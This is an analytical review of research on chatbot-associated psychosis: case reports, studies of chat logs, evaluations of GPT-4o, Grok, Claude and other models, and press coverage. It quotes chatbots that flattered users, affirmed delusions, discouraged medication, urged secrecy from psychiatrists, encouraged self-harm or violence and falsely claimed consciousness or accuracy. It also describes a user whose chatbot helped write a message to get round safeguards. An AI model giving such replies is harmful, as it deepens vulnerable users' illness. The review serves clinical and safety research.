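The two figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's covers one week, and some of the same people would presumably appear again the next week. Vanderbilt's covers more than three years and counts each patient once.

Nobody examined the users whom OpenAI counted, and some were probably not ill. The company acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. For example, 300 in a million users might really show signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI's detection system detects 80 per cent of them, it correctly flags 240 people. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, perhaps because they are writing a novel or joking, that adds about 500. It would then flag about 740 people, or 0.07 per cent of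 users, and about two-thirds of them would be false alarms.

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time when judging whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether the users were psychotic, so this agreement doesn't show how accurate the 0.07 per cent figure is.

If a fifth of the Central Denmark Region's 1.4 million residents used ChatGPT every week, OpenAI's estimate would imply that about 200 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. The Danish team found 11 patients with worsened delusions in nearly three years. Some of the 200 would be false alarms, some would have long-standing illnesses that the chatbot had not affected, and some would never see a psychiatrist or never mention ChatGPT to one. OpenAI could begin to separate these groups by inviting a random sample of the users it flags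 to interviews with independent psychiatrists.

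## What the chatbots said, and what that shows about mechanism

Hospital notes seldom record what a chatbot wrote to a patient, but a chat log preserves it word for word. Clinicians have described logs from Ms A, the Danish student, the London man and the 13-year-old girl. The only account of what "Noah" advised the 19-year-old is his treatment team's summary, and the report on Mr A quotes no chatbot replies.

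The troubling replies are of seven kinds:

- Validating the belief: ChatGPT told the London man that he had "a billion-pound brain" and the student that his work was groundbreaking. The girl's chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers.
- Denying illness: it told Ms A that she was not crazy, and the London man that he was "not lost in delusion".
- Urging secrecy: it advised the student to keep his ideas from people who did not understand him.
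- Discouraging medication: "Noah" encouraged the 19-year-old to skip doses, and ChatGPT argued against the London man's olanzapine.
- Supplying new material: it gave Ms A a list of her brother's online traces and linked the student's thoughts to world events. An AI program also produced the symbol that Mr A thought he recognised from childhood.
- Giving a warning and then weakening it: Ms A learned that she could not download her brother's consciousness, but that she could build an AI that sounded like him. The London man got advice to sleep, but when he reported insomnia ChatGPT told him he was "glowing from the inside out".
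- Vouching for itself: when the London man asked whether its answers were right, ChatGPT said they were "correct for your situation" and appealed to neuroscience. It also called him the first person it had "seen" turn a mushroom trip into a spiritual awakening with an AI, although it cannot look through other people's conversations to check.

Warnings that the chatbot later weakened are the hardest to judge. Someone who read Ms A's log only as far as the remark about her brother's consciousness would think ChatGPT had handled her rather well.

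### What a log leaves out

Shah and Morrin chose their quotations to illustrate particular themes, and the student's doctors printed only a few examples. Nobody has reported what share of any patient's log consisted of replies like these.

Even a complete conversation can lack information that affected the chatbot's answers:

- Other chats: a patient may have asked for a particular manner somewhere else, as Shah and Morrin acknowledge in the London case.
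- Stored memory: the log does not necessarily show which details ChatGPT brought in from earlier conversations.
- Custom instructions: a user can write a standing request, such as "always be encouraging", which the app applies to every chat without displaying it there.
- The exact model: OpenAI released several versions under the name GPT-4o, some more flattering than others.

It is usually clear how the user steered the chatbot, but the steering can be hard to interpret. Ms A told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy". Magical realism is a kind of fiction, and ChatGPT's image of a locked door that opens to the right knock fits the genre reasonably well.

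Sometimes the chatbot helps write the instructions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user pasted the message into one new conversation after another, revising it along the way. Someone who saw only a later conversation would think the user had written all of it.

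### From raters' approval to agreement with a delusion

The usual explanation for these replies is the training on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The proposed route has five steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of replies and, other things being equal, tend to favour the one that agrees with the user. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones a significant share of the time.
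2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It sees which reply won but not why, so it may treat agreement as a sign of quality.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly with the reward model.
4. A user types in a delusion, and the chatbot is now more likely to accept it than it would have been before this training.
5. The accepting reply becomes part of the conversation, and later replies build on it.

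Training a chatbot to score well on a reward model can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. A standard reward model then scores the agreeing reply higher by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the optimal response to that penalty multiplies the original odds of agreeing by e^(0.405/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 57-fold, and a chatbot that agreed half the time will agree 98 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't fully reach this optimum, and raters also reward accuracy, so the true effect should be smaller.

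*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier research had not established whether the increase in sycophancy came from the reward model, the method used to adjust the model, or the two together. It proposes a correction that stops agreement from rising during training and otherwise changes the model as little as possible. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that collecting more comparisons cannot solve the problem, because a choice between two replies does not record whether the rater found the chosen one better or only more agreeable.

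A chatbot could also mislead people without stating anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly logical user talking to a chatbot that gives only true facts but selects those that support the user's view. The user can still end up confident in something false. For example, a man with a theory about the stock market might hear only about the three years out of ten in which it would have worked. If this is right, training chatbots to be accurate would not be enough to prevent delusional spirals. But because the user is simulated, the result shows only that such a spiral is possible, not that any patient went through one.

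### Why the model replied as it did

A patient's log can support only the last part of this route, in which the chatbot accepts the delusion and builds on it. Ms A's log shows that ChatGPT encouraged her search for her brother, but not that it did so because raters liked agreement. Other processes could have produced much the same words. A model that no rater had judged would also tend to continue a mystical conversation in the same style. A chatbot may also treat a strange message as the opening of a story, or stay consistent with what it wrote earlier.

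A chatbot's explanation of its own replies doesn't help establish the mechanism. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a long conversation in which another model had encouraged a deluded user. They then told GPT-4o that this was a test and asked it to assess its performance. It answered that it had made "a consistent effort" to promote mental wellbeing, although the other model had written all the earlier replies.

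Even if GPT-4o caused the rise in recorded cases after its release, that would not show which part of its training was responsible. To find out, researchers need many more conversations than the case reports provide, or tests that change only one factor at a time.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the chats and GPT-5 for about 12 per cent, but the researchers could not identify which model nine of the users had talked to. They drew up 28 categories of message and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them. In a check of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the majority judgement of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

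The chatbots implied that they were conscious in 21 per cent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent. The paper gives the overall rate of sycophancy as more than 80 per cent in one place and more than 70 per cent in another, apparently because the second figure gives each user equal weight. Both figures make the chatbots sound worse than they were, because they count messages that summarise what the user has just said, which good therapists also do. Chatbots did this in 36 per cent of their messages.

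When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 10 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17 per cent of cases and encouraged it in a third. One passage gives the figure for encouraging violence as 17 per cent, perhaps because someone confused the two figures.

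All 19 users had reported harm, and the team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The team did not study ordinary users for comparison, so chatbots may flatter people just as much in conversations that harm nobody. It also lacked formal diagnoses of the users, and some logs were incomplete.

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by an overlapping team, uses nearly the same messages to study who was influencing whom. Its statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether each message will endorse a delusion. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect had halved by about the next reply. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies took two and a half turns to halve, and repeated delusional replies added to it. On average, the chatbot's earlier replies roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again, while the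 user's earlier messages raised them by about a quarter.

If the model is right, sycophancy is only part of the explanation. The user may introduce the delusion, but the chatbot then sustains it largely by staying consistent with itself. A chatbot would therefore need to change course after a bad reply, which is a different skill from avoiding one.

However, this conclusion depends on timing, which can mislead. If two people discuss a secret mission for an hour, each mention predicts the next, whether or not one causes the other. The method also shows only what each side wrote, not how firmly the user believed it or what was going on inside the chatbot.

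### Single messages to ChatGPT

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT with no earlier conversation to influence its replies. They wrote 79 messages that expressed psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and wording. In late August 2025 they sent each one to GPT-4o, GPT-5 Auto (then the default for paying users) and the free version that needs no account. Clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them.

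Every version did worse on the psychotic messages. The odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for these messages as for ordinary ones in the free version, 14 times as high in GPT-4o and 9 times as high in GPT-5 Auto. The uncertainty ranges for the two paid models overlap considerably (6 to 37 for GPT-4o and 4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto), so GPT-5 may not have been much of an improvement over GPT-4o.

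Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes the GPT-5 result as nine times the rate, but the ninefold figure refers to odds, which differ from rates. If 5 per cent of ordinary messages received a flawed reply, ninefold odds would mean flawed replies to about 32 per cent of psychotic messages, and 43-fold odds to about 69 per cent.

The study shows that ChatGPT could respond badly to a first message, when it had no earlier replies to stay consistent with. Messages expressing grandiosity were more likely to get poor replies than those expressing other delusions, which fits the many grandiose patients in the case reports. That comparison was exploratory, though, and a poor rating does not necessarily mean that ChatGPT agreed with the user, because a reply could also be rated lower for failing to recognise an emergency or suggest where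 to find help.

### One conversation, five chatbots

Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, tested the effect of a long conversation. In a 116-turn exchange with GPT-5 Instant, one of them played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

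The team then gave five models a test message, preceded by all of this conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it. The messages included one about stopping psychiatric medication and another about hiding the simulation belief from a psychiatrist. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting help.

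| Model | Developer | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google DeepMind | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | OpenAI | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | OpenAI | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half of the long conversation and 2.12 with all of it. Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew. A long delusional conversation therefore does not necessarily make a model less safe.

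Some of GPT-4o's replies closely resemble those in the patients' logs. When Lee wanted to stop his medication, it advised him to consult the prescriber, but accepted that mood stabilisers dulled his perception of the simulation and suggested recording what came through without them. The London man received a similarly weakened warning. GPT-4o also approved of Lee hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist, as ChatGPT had urged the student to keep his ideas from others.

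The results complicate the explanation that chatbots agree with delusions because they were trained on human approval. Developers presumably used some form of that training on all five models, so it cannot make agreement inevitable. The raters also scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and the two did not reliably occur together. GPT-4o praised Lee only mildly but treated almost everything he said as true. A developer who removed the praise might therefore leave a model that still accepts delusions, which is the more dangerous behavior.

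Lee is one invented patient, and the team usually collected only one reply to each message. When it tested Grok five more times on a veiled suicidal message, Grok affirmed the idea in four replies and hedged in one. The team also reached the models through developers' software rather than the apps patients use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps, and it compares the two kinds of access for ChatGPT.

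### Replaying the real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations rather than invented patients. The researchers took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 users in the earlier log study and had newer models answer the same messages. In the original chats, 86 per cent of the replies scored for delusional content endorsed a delusion, claimed consciousness or did something similar. GPT-5.4 did so in 16 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64 per cent and one version of Grok 4.20 in 70 per cent.

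The drop from 86 to 16 per cent exaggerates the progress. The researchers had picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would probably look better even from the same model. When they ran GPT-4o again, it scored only 50 per cent. The fairer comparison is between that figure and GPT-5.4's 16 per cent, which is still a large improvement. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32 per cent, so OpenAI's models got worse with GPT-4o and later improved.

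The rerun also shows how much a single log depends on chance and circumstance. GPT-4o often answered the same messages differently from the chatbot in the original conversation, so the London man might have received more cautious replies from ChatGPT on another evening.

More history again made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies to suicidal messages that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30 to 41 per cent. GPT-5.4 also gave more delusional replies as the history grew, whereas GPT-5.2 had become safer in the test with Lee. One possible reason is that Lee's conversation builds to an obvious emergency, while a real one may wander for hundreds of messages without looking so alarming. The two teams also measured different things, and Moore and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, to judge the replies.

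### Joining logs to medical records

These tests measure how models behave but not how their replies affect patients. In January 2026 UCSF announced a study with Stanford University that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The study was due to start later that year.

Sarma, one of the researchers, hopes to find patterns in the logs that predict a mental health crisis. Companies could then restrict a user's access, or alert the parents if the user is a child. Such patterns would be useful even if the chatbot did not cause the crisis.

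To learn about causes, the team would need to know whether patients got worse after particular kinds of reply. It could compare weeks when a chatbot endorsed a patient's delusion with weeks when it questioned the same delusion, and check both against the doctors' notes. The medical records would also show changes in medicine that might be missing from the chat logs. But the team could not learn from this study why a model replied as it did. Researchers would need to compare versions of the model from before and after each stage of training, and only the companies have those versions of commercial chatbots.

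### The user or the product?

Pierre and colleagues propose two risk factors in the way people use chatbots. One is immersion, in which conversations with a chatbot replace human company, including friends and relatives who might disagree. The other is deification, in which people regard the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or a kind of god. They cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more eager to use it and more likely to find it magical. They want researchers to examine preventive measures including better sleep, "digital detoxes" and greater "AI literacy".

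Amandeep Jutla, who also worked on the test of psychotic messages, objected in a letter to the journal. He argued that deification is a predictable result of how companies design and sell chatbots, not a misunderstanding by users. People have tended to treat text programs as human since ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, even when they know better. Companies add to this tendency by using mystical-looking logos and comparing chatbots to experts with doctorates and Nobel prizewinners. Jutla worries that talk of AI literacy shifts responsibility from companies to users, as he says the gambling industry did by directing attention to problem gamblers instead of its own practices.

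Jutla notes that Ms A understood language models well and became deluded anyway, so AI literacy did not protect her. Her case is not an obvious example of deification, because she named her chatbot after a butler and thought of GPT-5 as something to manipulate. Immersion fits her case better, though it could itself have been an early symptom.

The chat logs support Jutla's argument better than the companies' logos do. In all but one of the 19 users' logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as conscious, and the London man's ChatGPT claimed to be accurate. Some users may have learned to revere the chatbot from what it said about itself. The companies' claims can have this effect even if they are true. If a chatbot really is excellent at physics, a user has more reason to believe it when it praises his theory of physics.

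User education may still help some patients, as it perhaps helped the 19-year-old. Most people who used GPT-4o did not become psychotic, so differences between users must matter too.

The disagreement is partly about emphasis, because Pierre and colleagues also call for regulation and safer products. Jutla goes further and blames individual products less than the practice of presenting them all as "AI". The comparison of five chatbots does not support him on this point. Lee's messages to each chatbot were the same, and xAI and Anthropic both sell their products as AI, but Grok's risk score was about seven times Claude's.

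## What clinical detail adds to journalism

Journalists wrote about such patients before psychiatrists did. *Rolling Stone*, *The New York Times* and the technology site Futurism published accounts in May and June 2025. The report on Ms A, which according to UCSF is probably the first clinical description in a peer-reviewed journal, appeared at the end of that year. By then journalists had also published far more of the chatbots' messages than any doctor had.

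### Jacob Irwin and Ms A

One of the most thorough press accounts is The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025). It describes Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old IT worker from Wisconsin who came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had worked out how a spaceship could travel faster than light. The reporter, Julie Jargon, interviewed Irwin and his mother and read his conversations with ChatGPT from 1 May on. The table compares her article with the report by Pierre and colleagues on Ms A.

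| Item | Irwin, in the newspaper | Ms A, in the case report |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric history | Autism; no previous diagnosis of mental illness | Depression, anxiety, ADHD; no earlier psychosis or mania |
| Family history | Not mentioned | Mother with an anxiety disorder, grandfather with obsessive-compulsive disorder |
| Medicines | Not mentioned | An antidepressant and a stimulant, with doses |
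| Drug tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mental state | Delusions of grandeur | Agitation, disorganisation, pressured speech, racing ideas, delusions |
| Diagnosis | Severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms | Unspecified psychosis; bipolar disorder still to be ruled out |
| Treatment response | Better after a 17-day stay; no medicine named | Better on the third antipsychotic |
| Follow-up | Another episode in June; "much better" in July | Relapse after three months |
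| Chat log | Long quotations from both sides | A few short quotations |
| Consent | Interviews under his own name | No statement |

The newspaper quotes more of the chat log than the case report does, so its readers can see Irwin's doubts as well as ChatGPT's answers. He told ChatGPT that it sounded like "a hype man", and later that he hoped he wasn't crazy. It replied that crazy people don't stop to ask, which is nearly the same argument it used to persuade the London man that he wasn't manic. Pierre and colleagues quote too little of Ms A's chats to show how often she had doubts.

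Her medicines and psychiatric history make the most difference to how her case is interpreted. Without them, readers would see a medical professional with no history of psychosis who became deluded after two nights with a chatbot. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives a similar account in summarising a *New York Times* survey that apparently includes her. It mentions her ADHD medicine but leaves out her depression, her antidepressant and her relapse, so ChatGPT seems a more likely cause than it does in the full report.

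The description of her mental state also matters, because pressured speech and racing ideas suggest mania. Her grandfather's obsessive-compulsive disorder matters much less. It would have been more useful to know whether any relative had bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. The exact dose of cariprazine and the name "Alfred" don't help identify the cause.

The gaps in the reporting on Irwin's case are hard to interpret. A psychiatrist may record that no close relative has had bipolar disorder, but when a newspaper article doesn't mention relatives, the reporter may have asked and found nothing, she may never have asked, or the family may have wanted to keep the answer private. Case reports can have the same problem. Pierre and colleagues give no drug test result for Ms A, although she was taking a stimulant. The Danish student's psychiatrists list a dozen blood tests but no drug screen, so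 his history is the only evidence readers have that he took no drugs.

ChatGPT's "admission" that it had made Irwin worse, on which the newspaper's headline relies, is weak evidence. His mother had asked it to "self-report what went wrong", which assumed that something had gone wrong. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user would probably admit fault when asked that way, whether or not it was at fault.

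Consent affects how much outsiders can check. Because Irwin used his own name, other journalists and his lawyers could add to his story, whereas only Ms A's doctors can add to hers. The Danish student gave written consent and commented on a draft of his report, so he could correct mistakes, though he could presumably also ask for embarrassing details to be removed.

### What Irwin's medical records added

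In November 2025 Irwin sued OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes his medical records and chat logs, so readers can see how more clinical detail changes a press story. His lawyers chose the quotations, and some of their figures are slightly inconsistent. For example, they say he spent 63 days in hospital, but the stays they list add up to 57 at most.

The newspaper had mentioned only grandiose delusions, but the records suggest that he also had hallucinations. Staff wrote that he seemed to be "reacting to internal stimuli", a phrase doctors use when a patient appears to be hearing or seeing things that aren't there. During his second stay he talked to people who did not exist, and he thought the government was trying to kill him and his family.

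Irwin's diagnosis is less certain than it seemed. In June a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". Doctors do not normally use that diagnosis when mania explains the psychosis, so the psychiatrist apparently disagreed with the hospital, which had diagnosed a manic episode. ChatGPT's stored notes on Irwin also mention a "deep depression" after a relationship ended in December. If a doctor had confirmed a depressive episode before the mania, bipolar disorder would be more likely. But the note only summarises what Irwin had told ChatGPT, and people often use the word "depression" for ordinary sadness after a breakup.

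The dates of his relapses are the most important addition. He returned to hospital on 28 June, believing that he was a computer directed by AI, and again on 25 July, five days after the newspaper had reported that he was doing much better. According to his lawyers, he had stopped using ChatGPT about two months before he went back to it on 26 July. If so, ChatGPT's replies did not set off either relapse, though they could still have helped to start the first episode. On 26 July ChatGPT greeted him as "you glorious maniac", an appalling thing to say to a man who had gone back into hospital the day before, but the greeting could not have caused that readmission.

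The complaint also includes a dated count of messages, which the published case reports lack. Irwin usually sent between 5 and 20 a day. He sent 467 on 18 and 19 May and 1,460 on 21 and 22 May. This increase came before his family noticed him behaving oddly at his birthday party on 24 May. But his lawyers say he had already gone days without sleep by 19 May, and writing hundreds of messages can be a symptom of mania, much like talking too fast.

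Irwin began discussing his spaceship with ChatGPT in March, but the newspaper reviewed only the part of the log from 1 May onward. Its long quotations therefore show ChatGPT encouraging an established idea but don't show how the idea began.

In Steakin (2025), *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, Irwin describes feeling that he was the only person who could stop a catastrophe, and asks whether anyone in that position would let themselves sleep. A hospital note might record only "insomnia", but his account suggests that the delusion was keeping him awake, which would then have made the mania worse.

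### A path drawn from press cases

Hamilton Morrin and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find a pattern in press stories. They posted *Delusions by design* as a preprint in July 2025, drawing on 17 accounts published in May and June. In some of them they saw a progression "from benign practical use to a pathological and/or consuming fixation", as quoted by Landymore, in *New Paper Finds Cases of “AI Psychosis” Manifesting Differently From Schizophrenia*. The path runs roughly as follows:

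1. Someone uses a chatbot for ordinary tasks and comes to trust it.
2. They start asking it about personal matters, and the answers seem unusually meaningful.
3. The conversation settles on one theme, such as a spiritual mission.
4. User and chatbot move further and further from what other people believe, which the team calls "epistemic drift".
5. The person stops checking the belief against reality and acts on it.

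Morrin's team wrote in the preprint that it is unclear whether this path can lead to psychosis in people without an existing vulnerability. In a short version published a year later, also called *Delusions by design*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots reinforce delusions but that current evidence does not show that they cause new cases of schizophrenia. That leaves open whether they can cause a brief psychosis or a manic episode.

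The press stories could not settle the matter because they had the same gaps as the article on Irwin. For example, anyone classifying Irwin from the newspaper alone would have concluded, probably wrongly, that he had only delusions, which is what Morrin told Scientific American about the 17. Irwin's story appeared too late for him to be one of the 17, but some of their stories may also have left out symptoms.

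Details can also get mixed up when clinicians retell press stories. In *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues rightly warn that media reports cannot establish a cause, but the "James" they discuss seems to combine two men from separate news stories. One is a father from New York State whose trouble began in May 2025, according to Gold, in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*. The other tried to hang himself after about twelve weeks of using ChatGPT.

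Starting with ordinary chatbot use does little to distinguish people who become deluded, because almost everyone starts that way. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for work, 300 of them go on to ask it about their private lives, and one of the 300 becomes deluded. The other 299 took the same first steps and came to no harm, even though those steps seem to lead straight to psychosis when traced back from the one case.

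The Danish student's case is a useful check on this path because his psychiatrists, who say he followed it, had the full chat log and a proper clinical history. But they already knew the path when they wrote up his case, and its steps are loose enough to fit many histories. It is unclear, for instance, how much trust would count as the first step. The student also came forward because he recognised himself in an article about American cases. A Dane whose delusions had begun in some other way would have been less likely to contact the newspaper.

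Irwin largely followed the path, going from IT problems to physics to his private life. The other patients fit it less well. Ms A asked mundane questions too, but she was looking for her dead brother almost from the start. The 19-year-old believed he was receiving coded messages before he began spending his evenings with "Noah". The London man had used AI without trouble for years, until he took a large quantity of drugs. The path is one way into these delusions. To find out how often people take it, researchers would have to define the steps in advance and follow a large group of ordinary users.

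### What reporters found and doctors missed

Reporters reached people whom doctors might never have met, because someone may lose his savings and his marriage without ever needing to be hospitalized. James told CNN that he spent nearly $1,000 on a computer system to "free the digital God from its prison". Another man, interviewed by CBS News, spent six months and a lot of money on a chatbot that was supposed to help people with trauma. He was usually at his computer until two in the morning and back at six.

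Both men began to understand what had happened when they came across news coverage of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had believed that he and ChatGPT had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. James was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in *The New York Times*. A few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me", according to Michigan Public (2026).

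James's belief apparently gave way to a newspaper article, which is encouraging but makes the diagnosis less certain, because a delusion is supposed to resist contrary evidence. He may never have been psychotic, or he may already have been recovering. Someone else's story may also persuade a person when an argument about their own belief would not. A psychiatrist who had examined James that week could have said more. Doctors could try showing such articles to patients, ideally once the patients have begun to doubt their beliefs.

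The Danish student already knew he had been psychotic when he read the article about the American cases. Its main effect for him was that his psychiatrist read the chat log, which nobody had asked about during his stay.

Journalists also noticed early that long conversations could weaken a chatbot's safeguards, as the *Wall Street Journal* team describes in its Online Journalism Awards entry, *The dangerous consequences of chatbot delusions*. Researchers later found the same problem in GPT-4o when they tested it with a long delusional conversation.

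Reporters also publish much faster than psychiatrists. The article on Irwin appeared less than two months after he first went into hospital. The Danish report took more than a year, by which time OpenAI had replaced the model the student probably used. But the article on Irwin came out too early to cover his longest hospital stay, which began the following week.

### How each side chooses its cases

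The people in press stories have usually recovered enough to give an interview and kept a chat log worth quoting. Reporters also prefer people who seemed well beforehand, because psychosis is less surprising in a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years. "No psychiatric history" is therefore probably more common in the press than among patients generally. The stories also aren't independent of one another. James and the man on CBS are both connected to Brooks, and some of the 19 users in the chat log study had already been in the news.

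Doctors select cases differently from journalists. They mostly see people who are ill enough for a relative or the police to bring them in, and they often don't ask about chatbots or get to read the chat logs. They also tend to publish what is new. The reports on Ms A, the London man and the Danish student are all presented as among the first of their kind. Once such cases are familiar, a psychiatrist may not write up another one, and a journal may not accept it.

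These biases partly offset each other. Press coverage probably makes AI-associated psychosis seem more common among healthy people than it is, while hospital cases make it seem more severe than it is. Neither source provides much information about people who used a chatbot just as heavily and stayed well.

### Press surveys of clinicians

In January 2026 *The New York Times* published the views of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists on patients who used chatbots. These clinicians had met the patients, as in a case report, and the newspaper could gather their impressions far sooner than a journal could have published a hundred case reports. Most of their accounts were negative, but they also described benefits, such as practising skills between sessions.

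Its most useful figure comes from a forensic psychiatrist in California. She had evaluated about 30 people accused of violent felonies in the previous year, and in two of them a chatbot had intensified delusional thinking before the crime. Knowing how many people she evaluated makes it possible to estimate a share, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent. The estimate also applies only to people charged with serious violence.

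A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. The records review found only about twelve cases a year across the medical centre after GPT-4o's release. Either she sees an unusual share of such patients, or she counts cases the reviewers would have left out, or doctors' notes miss many cases. Some of her seven patients may also be among the 28 in the review, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

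The survey also has the weaknesses of both forms. Clinicians with a striking story had more reason to reply, and readers cannot check their diagnoses. Retelling adds errors. For example, Becker's Behavioral Health gives OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07 per cent of users as a monthly figure.

### What a case report should contain

Medicine already has a standard for case reports. The CARE guidelines, a checklist first published in 2013, ask authors for a timeline, the relevant history, test results, the reasoning behind the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up, the patient's own perspective and informed consent. They were not written with chatbots in mind. A useful report on AI-associated psychosis would need at least these facts:

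- Dates: when the patient first used a chatbot, when heavy use began, when the first symptom appeared, and who supplied each date.
- History: previous illness, including milder mood problems and unusual beliefs, and illness in relatives. Authors should say what they asked about and did not find.
- Other causes: sleep, stress, medicines and drugs in the weeks beforehand, with the result of a drug test or a statement that nobody did one.
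- Mental state and diagnosis: mood, hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions, and the diagnoses the doctors rejected.
- The chatbot: the product and model, hours or messages per day, and any stored memory or custom instructions.
- The log: how much of it the doctors read, who introduced the main ideas, and how they chose the quotations. Cautious replies belong in the report too.
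- Treatment: when each medicine started and stopped, and separately when chatbot use stopped and resumed.
- Follow-up: relapses, and whether the patient was using a chatbot before each one. A year is a reasonable minimum when bipolar disorder is possible.
- Consent and discovery: what the patient agreed to, and how the case came to the authors' attention.

Of the published reports, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* comes closest. Shah and Morrin give the amounts of each drug the patient took, describe the warnings and the encouragement in the transcript, and include his own account. They do not give a drug test result or describe his chatbot use before he took the drugs.

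Privacy is the main obstacle to publishing more of the logs, since people tell chatbots things they would not want in a medical journal. But doctors could publish a daily count of messages alongside the patient's sleep and symptoms without quoting any of the messages. The Danish student's psychiatrists have his full log, and his smartwatch recorded his sleep, so they may still be able to publish this data for him.
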